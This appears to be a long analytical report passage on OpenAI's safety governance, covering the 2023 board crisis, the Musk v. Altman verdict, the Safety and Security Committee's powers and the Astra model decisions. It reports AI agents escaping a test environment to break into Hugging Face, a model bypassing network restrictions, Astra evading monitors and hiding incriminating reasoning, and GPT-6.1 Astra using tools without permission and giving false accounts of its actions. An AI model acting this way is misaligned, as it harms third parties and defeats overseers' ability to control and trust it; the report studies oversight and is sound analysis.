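Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised the petition, according to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*. Nadella told the jury that he feared the departing staff would start a new company and wanted to keep them together "one way or the other". But his offer of jobs made the threat in the letter much more credible, because 750 people could leave at once without each having to find work. It also strengthened Altman's position in the negotiations. When D'Angelo tried to get the board to agree to a new configuration,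 Altman and Nadella told him it did not work.

Murati said she wanted Altman back because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and Campbell gave a similar account. Fear of collapse is therefore the explanation best supported by the testimony, and it explains why even Altman's critics signed. But it is partly circular, since the company was in danger mainly because its staff were threatening to leave, in a letter that listed Murati's name first.

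An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has 100 employees. Twenty will leave whatever the others do, out of loyalty to the old boss or worry about their shares. Another 30 will leave once 20 have gone, because they will then think the company is failing, and the remaining 50 will leave once half the company has. All 100 leave, although 80 of them had no quarrel with the board. If a trusted executive persuades five of the first 20 to wait, only 15 people leave.

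The five explanations could all be true if something like this happened at OpenAI. Loyalty and money would have motivated the first people, fear would have motivated the rest, and Microsoft's offer would have made everyone more willing to leave. Murati was best placed to slow it down, since she was interim chief executive and a known critic of Altman. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

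After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could still have refused to resign, because they were a majority of the four who remained. Sutskever recalled that when executives said the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer is a defensible reading of the directors' duty, because they were responsible for the mission and not for the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he thought the answer that week was "definitely" no.

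If Altman had not returned, OpenAI's staff would have carried on building AI at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft had also obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property earlier in 2023, according to Local News Matters (2026). A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that losing the staff to Microsoft was worse than having Altman back.

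### Legal authority and legitimacy

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the investigation agreed in the settlement, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The board lacked legitimacy, however, which requires the people who must obey a decision to accept it even if they dislike it. Even if a court had confirmed the board's right to appoint Shear, it could not have made 750 people work for him.

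The directors skipped several steps that might have made their decision more widely accepted. They did not hear from Altman or Brockman, review their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) coverage of Toner's testimony. They skipped these steps mainly to keep their discussions secret. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. Toner similarly said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board.

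This fear was reasonable, given how quickly Altman's supporters reversed the decision, but it kept the directors from checking their evidence. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not speak to Kwon or several other people it named. Asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. Toner testified that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without DSB review. Sutskever's memo had a section on the same dispute, yet he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. An outside lawyer could have interviewed a few of these people, although each interview would have made a leak more likely.

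The directors also announced Murati's appointment without being sure that she would defend Altman's dismissal. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not seem to understand that this was largely up to her. The directors seem to have assumed that she would defend the dismissal because she had supplied so much of the case for it. They could have asked her on Thursday to sign a statement to staff, and waited if she refused.

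The directors also said little after the dismissal, which their earlier secrecy does not explain. This was partly because their case was hard to put into a short announcement. Toner testified that they acted on "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Hagey has also reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from Murati.

But the DSB's records on GPT-4 and the employee's tip about the India test did not depend on her. The directors could have described both to staff, who could then have checked and debated the facts instead of having to guess what "not consistently candid" meant.

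Suspending Altman during an investigation might have worked better than dismissing him. The directors could still have kept the plan secret until the day they acted, and Altman would then have had a hearing. Employees expecting findings in six weeks would have had less reason to resign immediately than if they thought the decision was final. Suspension could still have failed, because Altman could have phoned staff and the share sale would have been in doubt anyway.

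In a 2024 article for the Economist, Toner and McCauley drew the broader lesson that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. The dismissal is only limited evidence for this, because a better-prepared board might have kept the staff's support. But a safeguard is weak if it works only when part-time directors handle a crisis almost perfectly over one weekend.

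### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

The trial at which these witnesses testified ended on 18 May 2026. After less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that the jurors found any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022. Musk said he would appeal.

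The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him. Musk was not suing over the dismissal, which took place more than a year after the last of the cut-off dates, so the jurors did not need to judge it. Altman told them that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been a breakdown of trust. The court did not have to resolve the conflict between his account and the testimony of Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who had all described him under oath as less than honest.

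## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's directors still had no direct way to hold back an individual model. They got one in September 2024, when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gained the power to delay releases. The committee had started that May as an advisory group that included Altman. In October 2025, its power to delay releases became part of OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general.

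### From advice to delay

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Both leaders resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

The board formed the SSC on 28 May, about two weeks later, to review OpenAI's safeguards. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Altman, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and five senior employees, including the heads of security and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as Altman leading a new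 team with the same job as the one he had dismantled. That was not quite right, because Taylor was the chair and the earlier team, Superalignment, had done research. OpenAI knew that former employees were critical and expected more criticism, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*.

The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes, and one of its recommendations was to make the committee more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the resulting changes on 16 September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the five employees left. The committee, which could previously only make recommendations, now had authority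 to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The announcement left the extent of this authority partly unclear. The committee held it "along with the full board", which Altman had rejoined in March 2024. If the committee needed the board's agreement to delay a launch, he still had a vote. OpenAI's leadership was also to brief the committee on "major" model releases, and OpenAI (2025) used the same word in an update on its safety commitments the following February. Unless the committee itself decides which releases are major, there could be another dispute like the one over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review.

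The committee would also hear regularly from OpenAI's safety and security teams, a clear improvement over 2023 because its information would not have to come through the chief executive.

The first model the committee reviewed, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, was o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is dated 15 September, so the committee could probably only give advice when it reviewed o1.

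### The restructuring agreements, clause by clause

OpenAI's board had created the committee's powers and, until OpenAI asked to restructure, could have taken them away without telling anyone. The first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the final plan, the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the PBC's board and a stake of about 26%, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion.

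The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a legal basis for intervening in OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. In October 2025 each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments, and the two lists are nearly the same. California's list is in a six-page contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which covers safety in paragraphs 8 to 14.

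Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors and the members of the SSC must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This duty is much stricter than the one PBC directors normally have. But OpenAI's mission is broad enough to support either side in many disputes. A director could vote to launch a risky model on the grounds that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, and it would be hard to prove that the director was really thinking about revenue. The duty also doesn't cover the managers and engineers who make most of the everyday decisions about safety.

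Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC as a committee of the Foundation and has the Foundation and the PBC sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the PBC can't release a model until the committee approves it. But the right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI's published safety framework at the time let leadership decide and the committee step in afterwards. The contract would show which arrangement the parties meant.

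Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the PBC's. Kolter, whom the paragraph names as the first chair, can attend all the PBC board's meetings as an observer and receives all the safety information its directors get. This access would have helped if one group of directors had been hiding things from another. But in the disputes of 2022 and 2023, management had not informed any of the directors, so a chair with the same information as the board would not have known either.

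Under paragraph 11 of the agreement, the SSC "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model is within the risk limits of OpenAI's own policy. Management therefore cannot answer an objection just by showing that the model passed its tests. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to this authority, but it does not need his consent, and the paragraph sets no minimum notice period. Abolishing the veto would plainly breach the agreement, but it is less clear whether narrowing it would.

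Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others. Paragraph 13 is more useful to the SSC because it requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the committee could have its own staff if the board wanted it to. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the chair, who sits only on the Foundation's board.

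### Who can enforce them

The parties to California's agreement are the attorney general and the Foundation. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no penalties and gives no role to the SSC or to OpenAI's employees and users. If management ignored the committee, its members could ask the Foundation's board to dismiss the PBC's directors, but the two boards had the same members, apart from Kolter, when the agreement took effect. It would be more realistic for the committee to tell the attorney general.

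The attorney general routinely gets some information from OpenAI. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. He gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change in the PBC's mission. The agreement does not require regular meetings with the SSC, which seems like an oversight, because its members are the most likely to know that something has gone wrong.

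Outsiders have to take the SSC's powers largely on trust. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution, the contract containing the approval right, or the agreement under which the PBC supplies staff and resources. It also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, asks for example whether the SSC had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which might or might not count as one. OpenAI must give the attorney general the approval contract, so he should be able to tell whether the company is complying with it.

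The first reactions to the agreements were mixed. Not For Private Gain's earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. According to a CalMatters article carried by Route Fifty, OpenAI did not answer the outlet's request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That may be true, but they also made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI's board can no longer do so quietly.

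### Two requests for delay

A week after the agreements, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He said that it could request delays "until certain mitigations are met".

Kolter gave an answer six months later, when he testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript.

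The two formal delays and the requests for data are the best public evidence that the committee has real power. The requests may be even more informative than the delays, because the launches waited for the answers. So OpenAI's default rule seems to have been that a model waits for the committee's final review, or at least management acted as if it was.

Still, the testimony covers only what the committee did when management cooperated. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is unclear how significant they were. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respected the committee's judgment, or that the committee asked only for things they could easily accept. A case in which the committee refused a launch that management badly wanted would help distinguish these explanations, but none has become public. Kolter was also a director of one of the defendants,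 and evidence that the nonprofit still had control helped OpenAI's case.

His refusal to answer in 2025 is harder to justify in hindsight. Keeping the committee's discussions private probably helps staff speak openly and may make it easier for managers to give way. But these reasons apply mostly to the details, and OpenAI could publish a yearly count of formal delays without naming a model. The public learned the number only because one of OpenAI's founders sued the company.

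### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests, according to KQED.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of no use here because the breach happened during internal testing and one of the two models involved was unreleased. The committee could have made a difference only through its wider authority to oversee how OpenAI develops models, and only if it had known that something was wrong.

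OpenAI had time to tell the committee. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and restarted the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. On each of these dates someone had to decide whether to continue, and a reviewer with no stake in the schedule might have decided differently.

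OpenAI has not said whether anyone informed the SSC before the attack. If nobody did, the committee had much the same problem as the directors had with the Bing test in India. If somebody did, the committee either accepted the advice to continue or failed to act in time. The first explanation seems more likely to me, because an engineer dealing with a test that is going wrong has little reason to think of telling a board committee.

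OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the breach. That is a sensible job for the committee, although its members may be examining a failure that is partly their own. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Most of these incidents were not attacks on other companies, but the committee would have had to study at least 20 cases to understand even a quarter of them.

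### The September 2026 critique

Whether the committee could do that much work is the main question in the Not For Private Gain report, which came out in September 2026. Its five authors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode, an AI policy nonprofit. Both groups had campaigned against the restructuring, and OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, during the Musk lawsuit. They are therefore not neutral, but they credit OpenAI where they can, and their ratings of the seven safety paragraphs are fairly cautious:

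| Paragraph | Commitment | Critics' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | SSC's oversight and approval right | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | Chair's separate seat and access to information | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | Power to halt releases | Compliant |
| 12 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant |
| 13 | Staff and resources for the Foundation | Potentially noncompliant |
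| 14 | Second director on the Foundation's board alone | To be determined |

The rating for paragraph 11 is based on Kolter's testimony. The two ratings of "presumed compliant" mean mainly that nobody outside OpenAI has seen evidence of a breach.

The critics' most convincing complaint is about staff. All the committee's members are part-time, and the critics found no public sign that anyone works for it. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. If five members each gave the committee one day a week, a generous estimate for someone who also runs a company, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. The committee may borrow staff from the PBC, but they would be checking their own managers' work.

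Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests that OpenAI does not think of the Foundation as a safety organisation. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". He had been asked about staff for safety research, so his answer was partly fair. But if Taylor, as chair, believed the Foundation was supposed to check the PBC's safety decisions, he might have mentioned it.

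When critics objected to the overlapping boards, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, and six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Of those six, only D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large OpenAI customer, was on the SSC. In principle, the overlap should matter least for safety, because paragraph 8 gives directors the same duty to the mission on both boards. But a director who has just approved a sales forecast knows what a delay will cost and may find it harder to ask for one.

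Their case that OpenAI may have broken paragraph 8 is weaker. They infer it from the Hugging Face breach, which they consider foreseeable and avoidable. But carelessness is different from putting profit first, and the paragraph does not bind the staff who kept the tests running. To show a violation, the attorney general would need evidence that directors took part in these decisions and considered money when making them.

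The critics also object that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, since April 2025, and that the framework does not reflect the SSC's power to require safeguards. The second objection is only partly right. The framework does allow the committee to reverse leadership's decisions, but it does not describe the stronger power in the agreements, under which the committee can stop a model that passes every test.

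### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then evaluated AI models for the US government. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

His appointment came several weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which might have meant someone already on it, but Delaware's version just requires two directors who serve only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published about a year after the agreements, accepts that OpenAI had complied. It calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that the appointment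 was a public relations move after the breach.

That may well explain the timing, but Christiano was still a surprising choice for a company that wanted an easy reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

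So a company that gives a committee a veto does not always fill the committee with mild people, at least when the company has just had a public failure and needs to be believed. Christiano also brings technical knowledge that only Kolter clearly had before. But if the other four members have stayed, three of the five still sit on both boards and could outvote the two who do not. Like his colleagues, Christiano will also have trouble finding out about problems that nobody reports.

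That last difficulty may have worsened in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. This is only their account. But a committee without its own staff depends on employees willing to bring it bad news, so even a mistaken belief that doing so is dangerous would weaken it.

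### The lawsuit, the missing report and the stock market

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI's PBC and the Foundation, which is supposed to oversee OpenAI's safety. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

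Bonta brought two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. He did not claim that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreement, although he is one of the few people who could. One possible reason is that the agreement sets no penalties, while the unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Another is that it is easier to prove what OpenAI's agents did than what its directors were thinking. He has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could constrain OpenAI's testing more than the SSC has so far.

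OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies have had similar incidents, but his reply does not address what the committee knew before July.

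On the same day, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside research organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, mostly ones OpenAI had approved in advance, and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Such assessors could investigate some of what part-time directors cannot, particularly if they reported directly to the SSC.

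OpenAI could most easily answer its critics in the public report on its mission that paragraph 17 of the California agreement requires at least once a year. The critics had asked for the report to cover when the SSC had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and when it learned of the events that led to the breach. The first anniversary of the restructuring was in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December. Paragraph 17 sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year.

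OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner according to its finance chief. The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, which its board may give up after 21 days' notice to the attorney general. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that this control and the SSC's contract will both survive the listing. Even if they do, the committee will find it harder to ask for a delay. It can now hold back a model for two weeks without anyone outside noticing, but investors in a listed company would want to know why an expected launch had slipped, and the share price might fall before the committee had finished its review.

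## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Astra models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, handles routine safety reviews and makes recommendations to the chief executive. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down a model called Astra because of its skill at cyberattacks. It released Astra in September and withheld the next version a few weeks later. OpenAI explained each decision but said little about who made it.

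### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. A Preparedness team would test models and write reports, the SAG would review the reports, leadership would decide, and the board could veto the decision, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). That version also barred OpenAI from releasing any model whose risk scored above "medium" with safeguards in place.

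The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

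Automated tests come first, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is limited, the SAG can recommend a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, and the SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision. The SSC can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

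The 2025 version relies more on the SAG's judgement than the first one did, because OpenAI stopped re-running its capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on. OpenAI called that method flawed. The criticism has some merit, because a model that refuses a tester's question may still answer a more cleverly worded one. But management can dispute an opinion that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk more easily than it can dispute a test score.

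OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot veto a model release. OpenAI has stated that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". If the SAG asks for a three-week laboratory study, leadership decides whether to delay the launch. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members for one-year terms, and can remove a persistent objector by not renewing the appointment.

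The SAG does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, a power the DSB lacked in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI also commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. An override would therefore leave evidence that many people could find. That evidence would be clearer if leadership had to give written reasons and send them to the SSC, but the framework requires neither.

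A competitor's launch can also weaken the SAG's position. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The conditions are sensible, but leadership also decides whether OpenAI has met them.

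### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

The first well-documented strain on this process came with the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into about a week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the newspaper that safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet leadership's launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

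OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the preparedness team said staff had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, which was "just not the best way to do it". By this account, the disagreement was mostly about whether a week was long enough for the tests.

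Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was dangerous to release, or that the SAG objected and was overruled. But a fixed launch date leaves the SAG few useful options. Further tests and stronger safeguards both take time, so with a week to go, reviewers can only approve the launch or try to cancel it. They will probably try to cancel it only if the results are alarming, and a week of testing is less likely than a month to produce alarming results.

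OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature to the autumn for more safety testing. Splitting a release this way makes a delay less disruptive, because the company can keep its launch date and hold back only the part that worries the reviewers.

### The government's requests in June 2026

Two years later, the US government began to influence releases directly. On 24 June 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked for it. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Altman wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. Reuters traced the request to talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for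 science and technology policy.

OpenAI had good reason to comply, because the administration's treatment of Anthropic suggested that refusing a request might bring an order. In April, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, only with selected partners. In June, the administration used an emergency export control directive to force Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model, apparently Fable, offline. SiliconANGLE describes that confrontation as the template for what followed.

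Approving customers one at a time is a form of conditional approval, which is more power than the SAG formally has. In early August the administration briefed some companies on a more formal process for evaluating models before release. Companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

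### Slowing Astra down

OpenAI made the August decision itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It said it would slow Astra's development, test it more heavily, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

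Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it worked out the safeguards while Astra was waiting for them.

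OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first results. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other. It also extended its automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. By default, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who let the tests continue before the Hugging Face attack would first have had to show that nothing was wrong. The rule gives the teams on call a narrow power to stop an experiment, whereas the SAG can only recommend stopping a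 release.

On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August.

### The first Critical release

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

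OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on what "halt" means. It paused many tasks and resumed each one once that task met the new security rules, while some smaller-scale training continued. A sympathetic reader could say that OpenAI set a standard and then met it. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising measures that the framework should already have contained. The critics have the stronger argument, because a standard is most useful when people write it before they know which model it will delay.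 OpenAI wrote this standard, applied it and declared that Astra had met it, all within four weeks and while a launch was pending.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour was also mixed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

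Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the opposite ranking in a different experiment. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so in a smaller set of runs.

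Both experiments left out the released model's safeguards, so the safeguards cannot explain the difference. The tests probably measured different behaviors, and the institute cautioned that models may behave differently when a scenario seems simulated. A reviewer would have thought Astra much safer than Sol after seeing only OpenAI's test, but more dangerous after seeing only the institute's. The institute tested Astra before its release but published the findings on 28 September. It is unclear whether the SAG had seen them when OpenAI decided to launch.

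OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another weakness. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This admission was important because monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on for the launch. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break the rules in the first place.

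### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission and gave testers false accounts of its actions.

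Press reports of the decision give no test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports only that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Some of the same coverage included the British institute's figures, but those are for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

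The first failing was connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy than earlier models. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". If a file is locked, a lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one may look for somebody's password. Customers would have liked the improvement, which makes the decision to withhold the model more impressive.

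The timing was also bad for OpenAI, which announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). This is probably the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned launch for safety reasons.

But a launch that week would also have been awkward. On 20 September, a model in training had exploited a configuration error to get around OpenAI's network restrictions. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at the White House the next day. A similar decision in a quiet month would be better evidence that the company's review process can stop a launch.

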